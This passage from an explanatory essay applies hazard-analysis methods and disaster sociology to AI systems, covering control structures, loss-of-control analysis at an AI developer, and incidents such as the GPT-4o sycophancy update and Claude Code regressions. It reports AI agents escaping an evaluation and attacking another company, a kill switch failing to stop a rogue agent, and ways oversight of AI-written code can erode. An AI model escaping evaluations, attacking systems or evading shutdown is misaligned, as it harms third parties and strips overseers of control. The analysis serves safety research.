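**Step 2: the control structure.** Next the analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, the actions they take and the feedback they receive. By convention, the controllers with the most authority go at the top, actions point down and feedback points up. In words, the diagram for the assistant might look like this:

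- The product manager decides what text the filter reads. The feedback is the cost of running the assistant and the two owners' test scores.
- The summariser's owner decides what the notes should keep. The feedback is the share of facts that survive.
- The filter's owner sets how sensitive the filter is. The feedback is the share of worrying statements that it catches in the text it receives.
- The filter raises alerts. The feedback is the notes.
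- The reviewer opens a case, offers help and closes the case. The feedback is the alert, the notes and anything the user says in reply.

Nobody on this list is told about worrying remarks that are left out of the notes. The product manager comes closest, but sees only two good test scores. An engineer could accurately diagram how data flows from the summariser to the filter without noticing this gap, because the diagram would show only the connections that exist, and the problem is a missing connection.

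**In step 3, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions.** For each action in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could create a hazard. The controller might not take the action, might take it when it shouldn't, might take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might stop too soon or carry on too long. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) divides the description of an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters most, because a filter that raises no alert is working correctly in most conversations.

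| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The filter raises no alert when a user makes a worrying remark in passing (H-1) | The filter must receive worrying remarks even if they are brief or off the topic |
| Taken in the wrong context | The product manager switches the filter to notes alone when the notes omit worrying remarks (H-1) | Before changing what the filter reads, the product manager must find out how many worrying remarks the change would lose |
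| Taken too often | The filter raises so many alerts about harmless remarks that reviewers can't keep up (H-2, H-3) | The filter's owner must set its sensitivity with the reviewers' capacity in mind |
| Taken too late | The filter raises an alert only after the conversation has ended, because it waits for the notes (H-1) | The filter must check each statement within a time limit that the reviewers agree |
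| Stopped too soon | The reviewer closes a case while the user is still making worrying remarks (H-1) | The reviewer must see the user's recent messages before closing a case |

The first two rows cover the problem that makes the system catch only 59% of worrying passing remarks. The timing row covers a separate problem, which that figure doesn't reflect. Even a summariser that kept every remark would be too slow if it wrote its notes at the end of a long conversation.

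The number of questions in this step grows more slowly than the number of combinations an engineer would have to test. A system with 30 control actions requires 120 questions, four for each action, while just 12 components that can each be on or off have 4,096 combinations. This comparison slightly understates the work STPA requires, because each question can have many answers, depending on the context.

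**Step 4: loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe control action might happen. For the first row of the table, the possible reasons include:

- The summariser leaves the remark out of the notes.
- It keeps the remark but turns it into something milder, which the filter doesn't recognise.
- The filter's owner believes that the notes are nearly complete, having heard the 95% figure, and so never tests for missing remarks.
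- The summariser's owner doesn't know that the filter relies on the notes, and so treats passing remarks as unimportant.

Only the second reason involves anything like a malfunction. The last two concern what people know about each other's work, and testing either component further against its current requirements wouldn't reveal them.

New practitioners often get stuck when developing scenarios. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal method, partly to help them and partly so that others can check the list of scenarios for gaps.

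The requirements in the table don't conflict with component ownership. A supporter of clear interfaces could add them to the summariser's interface, and the summariser's owner could test for them from then on. STPA helps designers decide what the interface needs to include, which Parnas's rule leaves to their judgement. An example with a known hazard is an easy test of the method. A better test is whether people learn anything useful when they apply it to real AI systems.

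### Three AI systems and the PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, which they chose partly because the technology and the users' role differed from one to the next:

- A system in the Netherlands uses linear regression to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. A doctor makes the final decision.
- A system under development in Canada uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a human approving each dose.
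- Text-to-image models help artists to make storyboards for videos.

The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards she found against published research and with experts, and the two co-authors reviewed the work. She had more information about some systems than others. For the sepsis system, she relied on a published paper and one meeting with the system's developer and a data scientist. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image models, she conducted eight interviews and held a workshop with 15 people.

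Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's four steps worked for AI but needed some changes. The losses considered in STPA are usually deaths, injuries and damage, and they added others, such as patients' privacy and artists' creativity. They drew the boundaries of each system around the processes of developing and using it, because developers can control their data and design choices but not exactly what a model learns. Each system had three boundaries, which resulted in nine control diagrams in total.

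They also found that an AI component's role can change without anyone modifying the component. If doctors may ignore the sepsis warning, the warning is feedback that helps them decide. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning in effect becomes a controller of the doctors. The model's owner might not hear about such a change, and the model's test scores would stay the same.

One of the most common problems the researchers identified was a missing feedback loop between teams. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier, and nothing they learn about its faults gets back to that group. In the image case, developers could also receive safety requirements that were incomplete or came too late to act on before launch. The researchers add a type of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, updates or new uses change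 what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

From this work they wrote a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They claim four benefits for it. It should help analysts to:

1. find hazards at the level of the whole system, including ones that build up from several smaller problems;
2. take account of social causes and harms, not just technical ones;
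3. trace a harm back to the people who can do something about it;
4. keep track of new hazards as the system and its use change.

The sepsis system illustrates the first benefit. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy, yet a doctor could still misdiagnose a patient by misreading the model's warnings or trusting them too much. The third benefit is probably the most useful to component owners. A wrong diagnosis might come from a gap in the data, a weakness in the model, a doctor's misunderstanding or several of these together, and the analyst can use the control diagram to trace each possible cause to a team. Chowdhury and D'Souza's method also assigns responsibility to components, but only after a test has failed.

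These four benefits are the conclusions of the people who designed the guideline and did the analyses. The case studies don't compare the method with another, so they can't show how many of the hazards a careful FMEA or an ordinary discussion would have found. They do show that people can apply the steps to quite different kinds of AI and identify specific concerns about how teams work together.

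### A frontier developer reconstructed from public documents

The companies that build the most capable models don't appear to analyse their systems from the top down. Mylius found that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried to find out what such a method would add. They studied a generic AI developer that lets an AI agent write and change the company's internal code. By "loss of control" they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no inside access, so they based the developer on published safety frameworks, risk reports, regulations and other public material, and assumed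 it already had monitoring, human review and restrictions on what the agent could do.

They rejected FMEA because it deals with how individual components fail. They rejected fault trees partly because these need a clear triggering event, and people might lose control gradually without one. They also decided against estimating probabilities, since there is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Instead they used three methods that focus on how parts of a system work together.

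The first was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which engineers use when they have only an outline of how a system is supposed to run. The analyst checks that every control action has someone to carry it out, that this person gets feedback, and that different controllers coordinate. Carlucci and colleagues compiled such an outline for their generic developer and found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent items.

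Four control actions had no named owner. They were:

- keeping the policy on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model;
- reporting incidents.

The documents also named a role with the authority to expand a model's deployment temporarily before a full audit, but none with the authority to reduce it. They described several safeguards that enforce rules but did not say who writes or updates those rules. Reviewers look at one code change at a time, so a long series of small, acceptable changes could have a combined effect that nobody reviewed.

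This last finding is much like the problem of component ownership. Each safeguard may have an owner who keeps it running, while nobody is responsible for checking that the safeguards together are still strict enough.

The STPA analysis used a simple control structure with three controllers: the staff who oversee safety and security, the software engineer and the AI agent. In one unsafe control action, the oversight staff shut down the agent only after it had done something harmful. The analysis gave two possible reasons. The staff might recognise the danger but have to follow a slow approval procedure, or a warning might get lost or delayed on its way to them. In either case, every component could be working normally. The owner of the monitor might even count the second case as a success, because the monitor did detect the problem.

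Their third method was FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed. It treats a system as a set of connected activities and looks at how ordinary variations in several of them can combine. Carlucci and colleagues described four ways this could weaken the safeguards:

- Staff make many reasonable adjustments, such as granting exceptions, that all loosen the safeguards in the same direction.
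- The company upgrades the model while the safeguards still suit the old one.
- The AI writes so many of the tests and documents that its own judgement gradually becomes the standard for checking its work.
- Reviewers read the AI's explanation alongside its code and so tend to check the code against that explanation instead of assessing it independently.

The first of these matters most for component owners, because each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it. The company may think it has several independent layers of protection when the same problem could now pass through all of them. Dobbe makes a similar point by citing the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who concluded that safety measures tend to weaken under strong pressure to cut costs. Rasmussen thought this drift was predictable, so companies could watch for it.

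Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would not have produced any of these findings. That seems right, because no test of a model can show who has the authority to restrict its use. Their finding about unnamed owners, however, covers only what the company publishes, and they note that the owners may exist inside the company without appearing there. Two of the missing items, the assessments of catastrophic risk and the quarterly summaries, correspond to legal obligations, which makes it more reasonable to expect a public answer about who is responsible.

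The evidence for the other findings is weaker. FRAM requires people to observe how staff actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues could only read about how the work is supposed to happen. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they don't rank them by likelihood or severity. They used language models to suggest scenarios and warn that this may have influenced which ones they considered. The method can also produce false leads. They dropped two of their early ideas, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

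An employee or auditor with the company's records could check most of this fairly quickly. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish summary figures, such as how long staff take to respond to alerts, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some details could help an attacker. But audits of whole AI systems and of the organisations that run them are currently uncommon.

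### What STPA depends on

Two analysts can study the same system and reach different results because they have to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for such methods and think the benefit is that others can see and question these decisions. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their results. This would help but also multiply the work.

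People disagree about how much work this analysis takes. The publisher of *Engineering a Safer World* describes the book's approach as cheaper and easier to use than existing ones, and Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more causes at lower cost in every comparison. They developed the method, so independent comparative trials and the experience of companies such as Google, which has run a pilot, are a better guide. Rismani and colleagues warn that PHASE takes time and expertise, and that a company that doesn't already value safety is unlikely to pay for it. The eight months of meetings about the insulin system give some idea of how long an analyst may need just to understand how one system works.

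Large systems are also hard to diagram in full. Carlucci and colleagues kept their diagrams simple because a full model of the monitoring, review and access rules would have been too dense to use. Leveson's supporters, who criticise engineers for breaking systems into parts, also have to leave things out. An analyst who draws "the safety filters" as a single box won't see a hazard that arises between two filters. The analyst probably has to start with a rough diagram and add detail where the worst losses seem possible.

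Diagrams of control and feedback also capture collaboration and informal influence poorly, as Rismani and colleagues note. The GPT-4o update shows why this could matter. If OpenAI had listed sycophancy as a hazard and drawn a control structure for its launch decision, it would probably have noticed the missing measurement. But the diagram would have included the testers' doubts as just another arrow, without showing that good test scores would count for more.

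Finally, an analyst using STPA still has to think of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development that engineers used to discover only once a system was in use, but Leveson doesn't claim that it reveals all of them. In *Safety III* (2020), she criticises Hollnagel for suggesting that safety engineers believe they can foresee everything that might go wrong, and says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this. The four types of unsafe control action prompt an analyst to ask when it would be dangerous for the filter not to act, but they don't supply the answer. An analyst who has never thought about passing remarks could write "when the user is in danger", fill in the rest of the table and still approve a filter that reads only the notes. A reviewer who has read hundreds of real conversations would be more likely to notice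 the problem.

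## The case that organisations hide hazards from themselves, and that some cannot be foreseen

A company can miss a hazard that some of its own staff have noticed. Several of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, and the company launched it anyway. Sociologists who study disasters think someone usually knows about the hazard beforehand, but the knowledge is scattered among different people, or colleagues find a reassuring explanation for the hazard.

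The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing that the parts of some systems will eventually interact in ways nobody could have foreseen, however well people share what they know. If he is right, better reporting won't be enough, and a company may have to make its system simpler or slower, or do without it.

### Turner's incubation period

For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents in Britain. He found that disasters usually followed what he called an incubation period, often years long, in which events built up that didn't fit people's beliefs about the danger. People overlooked these events or misread them, or each person knew about only a few.

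One of his cases was a collision at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer was moving slowly over a level crossing with automatic barriers when an express train hit it, killing 11 people. The crossing gave about 24 seconds' warning of a train, which was plenty for a car, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. The barriers worked as designed, and the transporter had an approved route and a police escort.

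This was an interaction hazard. The railway knew how long the warning lasted, and the haulage company knew how slowly its transporters moved. The company had written to the railway after a near miss at another automatic crossing, but the railway dismissed the complaint.

Turner worked backwards from disasters, which can make warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a company logs 1,000 unusual test results a year and two of them point to a serious hazard. An investigator who knows about the later disaster will go straight to those two, but the staff had to deal with all 1,000. Turner's evidence shows fairly well that disasters often have warnings, but not how many similar warnings are never followed by a disaster.

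### Vaughan and the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted to know why even the people closest to a hazard can stop seeing it as one. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch in a teleconference with NASA. The forecast was below freezing, and they worried that the seals would fail in the cold, but managers overruled them.

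Engineers had openly documented O-ring damage after earlier flights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing terrible happens. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also shifted the burden of proof from the people who wanted to launch to the engineers who wanted to wait, and they had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

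Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

(24/25)^24 ≈ 38%

None of those launches had taken place in such cold, so they were even poorer evidence about that particular morning.

Vaughan also used the case to explain structural secrecy, her term for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep people from knowing what colleagues know, without anyone meaning to hide it. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the recent problems with the seals or that Thiokol had at first advised against launching.

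In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe; they did not weigh lives against the schedule. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the pressures at Thiokol and NASA that kept the engineers' warnings from stopping the launch. On either account, encouraging the engineers to speak up would have changed little, because they had already done so.

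Better reporting can help with structural secrecy. It probably does much less against the normalisation of deviance, because the people involved already have the information and think they know what it means.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other General Motors (GM) cars, the key could slip from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. According to CBS News' *Engineer's "switch from hell" began GM recall woes*, a Cobalt stalled on a GM test track as early as 2004 when the driver's knee grazed the key fob. One of GM's quality managers had a similar stall and, like others at the company, considered it a matter of convenience, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

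GM later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. Valukas told the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 didn't know that the airbags would not inflate when the key was in Accessory. Disabling the airbags makes sense in a parked car, but staff didn't realise that it also left people unprotected when a moving car stalled, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

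Since the stalls looked like a nuisance, GM's committees debated whether the possible fixes were worth the money. One committee, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, brought together engineers from many of the car's systems. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explains that they were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part of the car affected another. The committee still missed this interaction hazard. Bringing together the owners of different components doesn't help much if nobody asks about the connection that matters.

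The investigation then ran into a second problem. The switch fell far short of GM's specification when an engineer approved it. In 2006 the same engineer authorised a stronger version but did not change the part number. Investigators spent years trying to understand why the accident record improved sharply from the 2008 models onwards, even though the switch was supposedly the same. The engineer also told GM's safety staff that he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

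People outside GM had connected the airbag failures with the switch as early as 2007, and GM's own databases held information that could have helped its staff do the same. In 2014 GM counted more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

This was partly an ordinary component failure, because the switch did not meet its specification. A stronger switch would have prevented many of the stalls. But engineers misjudged how dangerous the weak switch was because they didn't know how it affected the airbags. The Valukas report also criticised a sense among staff that someone else was responsible (GM Authority, 2014).

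Critics thought this explanation was too kind to the company. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accused Valukas of leaving out material showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. Clarence Ditlow, the centre's director, said in *Time* that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls across the industry between 1966 and 2013. If he is right, the engineers could have seen that a sudden loss of power is dangerous without knowing about the airbags.

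Ignorance of the airbag connection probably explains much of the early mistake, but it can't explain the last few years. By 2011 GM staff knew that airbags in Cobalts were repeatedly failing to inflate and that the switch might be the cause, and GM's outside lawyers had warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems would have accidents even if people never overlooked warnings, though he didn't deny that they do. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and it depends on two properties of a system.

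- **Complex interactions** are unfamiliar or unplanned sequences of events that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. Perrow contrasts them with linear interactions, which follow an expected and visible sequence, as on an assembly line.
- **Tight coupling** means that there is little slack between the parts. The process can't wait, the steps must happen in a fixed order, and there are few substitutes if something is missing. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause or find another way to do the job.

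Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two axes:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research and development firms | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |

When the parts of a system interact in complex ways, small faults can combine in a way that the people on duty don't understand. If the parts are also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident. He meant that the possibility of such accidents is built into the system, not that they are common.

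At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and the operators faced confusing and partly contradictory readings. Barkett and colleagues note that the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected, but not for the combination that occurred.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complex interactions require people on the spot to be free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires central control so that everyone follows set procedures quickly and exactly. He thought an organisation couldn't do both well. Extra safety devices might not help either, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

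An earlier incident and a warning weaken the case that the Three Mile Island accident was unforeseeable. The president's commission found that a similar incident had occurred at another plant in 1977. An engineer at the company that made both reactors then urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is the usual pattern. They call it a misconception that disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions, and say that people knew about the hazards but, for social, political and economic reasons, did not act on them.

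But Kroll and colleagues accept that components which work correctly can fail together because of unforeseen interactions. Their disagreement with Perrow is about whether anyone could have foreseen those interactions, which is very hard to settle. As with missing specifications, people can nearly always name afterwards the analysis that would have revealed the problem, but a team with limited time might not have chosen it.

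### Where an AI service falls on Perrow's axes

Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement, not measurement, and a modern AI service is harder to place than most. The interactions in a chat assistant are mostly complex, because a learned model mixes its inputs together, users' ratings can influence the next version, and staff see much of what happens only indirectly, through test scores. But some parts are quite linear. In the invented assistant, notes pass from the summariser to the risk filter in a simple sequence, and the failure is easy to understand once someone looks for it.

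How tightly a chat assistant is coupled depends on the timescale. Coupling is loose before a launch, because the company can wait, retrain the model or keep the old one. It is tighter during a conversation, because the answer reaches the user within seconds and nobody checks it first. A faulty update can also affect all users at once. Still, OpenAI had days to notice and reverse the GPT-4o update, whereas operators at a nuclear plant may have minutes. A chat assistant probably belongs closer to a research firm than to a nuclear plant on Perrow's chart.

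AI agents are more tightly coupled because they can take many actions on other computers before a person steps in. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they escaped an evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Companies can loosen this coupling by requiring a person's approval before an agent changes anything outside its test environment. This slows the work but gives people time to understand a problem before it spreads.

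### High-reliability research and Sagan's test

Not everyone accepted that accidents in such systems were inevitable. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how organisations in naval aviation, air traffic control and nuclear power ran complex, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few serious accidents. Their naval research focused on aircraft carriers. The organisational theorist Karl Weick later developed many of their ideas.

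In Kroll and colleagues' summary, high-reliability organisations tend to treat small irregularities as conditions that need attention, and to spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. They also tend to let some responsibilities overlap so that people can check each other's work, which departs from strict component ownership.

Weick liked the story of a seaman on the carrier USS Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until they found the tool. The seaman received a commendation for reporting his small mistake, even though the report had stopped everyone's work, and his superiors made it clear that they wanted others to report their mistakes too.

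Another practice is deference to expertise. Officers normally give the orders, but when something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. This is an answer to Perrow's dilemma because it lets an organisation switch between central control and local judgement as conditions change.

The researchers chose organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar organisations that had accidents, so it's hard to tell which practices accounted for those records. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times, whereas a company that changes its model every few months has much less chance to learn what normal looks like and so notice small departures from it.

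The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, although the case had seemed to favour the optimists because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm, which also triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had faulty wiring, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

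In another case a safety measure added to the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had a technical fault. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. A nuclear explosion there could have been mistaken for an attack, which is the error the bomber was meant to help prevent.

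Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also argued that people played down near misses to protect their units or careers, which made it harder for the organisation to learn from them. But his evidence doesn't rule out the more optimistic view. At Volk Field, for instance, a person intervened in time, and a routine check might have found the faulty wiring beforehand. The absence of an accidental war could reflect good practice, luck or both, and there is only one history to examine.

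### What 2026 writers say about AI companies

Kroll and colleagues think AI companies are repeating mistakes that safety researchers have understood for decades. The AUC in the title of their July 2026 paper is the "area under the curve", a common measure of a model's performance. They identify six lessons that companies have failed to learn:

- Organisations underestimate risk when each part of the organisation sees only some of it.
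- Rewards for growth and speed push safety aside.
- Constant rushing uses up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news when managers don't want to hear it.
- Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
- Companies shift responsibility onto operators and users.

Their evidence for these lessons comes mostly from outside AI laboratories. For example, Silicon Valley Bank changed assumptions in its risk model after an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after rates had risen. Their best-documented AI example is a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were explicitly worried about bias. This is good evidence that a concerned team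 can miss a hazard in its own design, but it doesn't show how often that happens at companies such as OpenAI.

Kroll and colleagues also doubt that appointing an official critic solves the problem. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect if coworkers regard the role as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think an organisation has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, instead of arguing about each one again when a deadline is close. OpenAI had no such agreement when its testers raised doubts about GPT-4o.

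In a September paper, Barkett and colleagues make a more specific argument about the leading AI laboratories, where they see four mechanisms at work. Competition pushes companies to release products. Companies take past launches without a catastrophe as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy separates safety researchers from the people who decide on launches. And independent oversight is weak, because the companies write and enforce most of their own safety rules. They compare this weak oversight with that of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

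The comparison with Boeing is an argument by analogy, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. As evidence about the laboratories, they cite resignations by safety researchers, changes in companies' safety policies, and models that do well on benchmarks but behave badly in use. This evidence fits the normalisation of deviance, but they concede that it also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

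Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new information about safety if it is learning, but if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and make the rules more permissive. The policies are public, so researchers could check this now, but the paper leaves it for future work.

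Their advice on gradual release doesn't depend on the answer. They want a company to move to the next stage only when it has positive evidence of safety, rather than continue unless someone proves there is a problem.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped to draft its framework for managing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He resigned shortly before The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* on 3 October 2026. Like Vaughan, he doesn't blame bad intentions. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without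 enough care.

Robinson objects in particular to "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that this approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he would like AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports, where layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning keep one person's error from becoming a disaster.

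Nuclear plants were Perrow's main example of a system that will have accidents despite such layers, so he would have found them an odd model. Redundancy also helps only if the layers can fail separately. If the invented assistant had a second risk filter that read the same notes as the first, neither could catch a remark that the summariser had dropped. Slow planning is perhaps the better part of Robinson's advice, because it gives people time to ask what the layers have in common.

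His essay is better evidence about OpenAI than any comparison with NASA, although it is the judgement of one person who left in protest. He also cites incidents, including one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. These show that safeguards failed, but not that staff had grown used to warning signs. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Constantin notes that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so the company still acts on at least some warnings.

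The GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a laboratory explaining away a warning, because both OpenAI and its employees have described what the testers noticed and why the company went ahead. But it was a single launch, and the normalisation of deviance happens gradually. Showing it would require similar records from many launches, including those where the testers' doubts turned out to be unfounded.

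## Can engineers who own one component foresee failures of the whole?

Comparing engineers' predictions with what then happened would be a fairer test of foresight than looking back after an accident, when it is easy to find someone who could have foreseen it. But companies seldom publish their engineers' predictions, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from an incident report by Anthropic, an older experiment on image captions, and interviews with people who build AI products.

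### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the company's Claude models. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that it had become less capable. In a late-April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | Dates in effect | Intended benefit | Result |
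|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to a session | The assistant became forgetful and repetitive |
| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, it sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the engineers knew about the loss and accepted it when they made medium the default. They misjudged how much users would mind. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company eventually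 changed the default back.

The second change involved a cache. Anthropic stores text that the model has recently processed to make the next request cheaper, and discards it after a period of inactivity. When a user returns after a long break, the model has to process the whole conversation again, which uses more of the user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. In a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant share of the allowance.

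The engineers wanted to shorten these conversations. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the history, where it shows the model why it made each edit. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping all of it. Instead, the following happened:

1. The user came back, and Claude Code told the API (the interface through which programs use the model) to keep only the latest block of reasoning. This was the intended behaviour.
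2. Claude Code then sent the same instruction with every later request in that session.
3. Each request discarded more reasoning, so the model carried on working with less and less record of why. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current step disappeared.
4. The shortened requests also missed the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

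A change meant to save users money had probably made their sessions more expensive.

According to Anthropic, the bug arose in the interaction between the way Claude Code manages a conversation, the API, and extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length. It got past several human and automated code reviews, tests of both small pieces of code and the whole program, automated verification, and daily use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which an ordinary test might never include.

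Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One was an internal-only experiment on how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limit came with a new model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic knew that the model was wordy and that this made it better at hard problems, but added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both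 Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks and the model usually solves 80% of them. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

so a fall of three points would look like ordinary variation. It would take about 1,400 tasks for such a fall to be twice the standard deviation. More tasks would help only if they were of a kind that the length limit affected, however, and Anthropic's remedy is mainly to use a wider range of evaluations. As with the GPT-4o update, the tests before launch didn't include the measurement that mattered.

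### Faults that overlap and faults that interact

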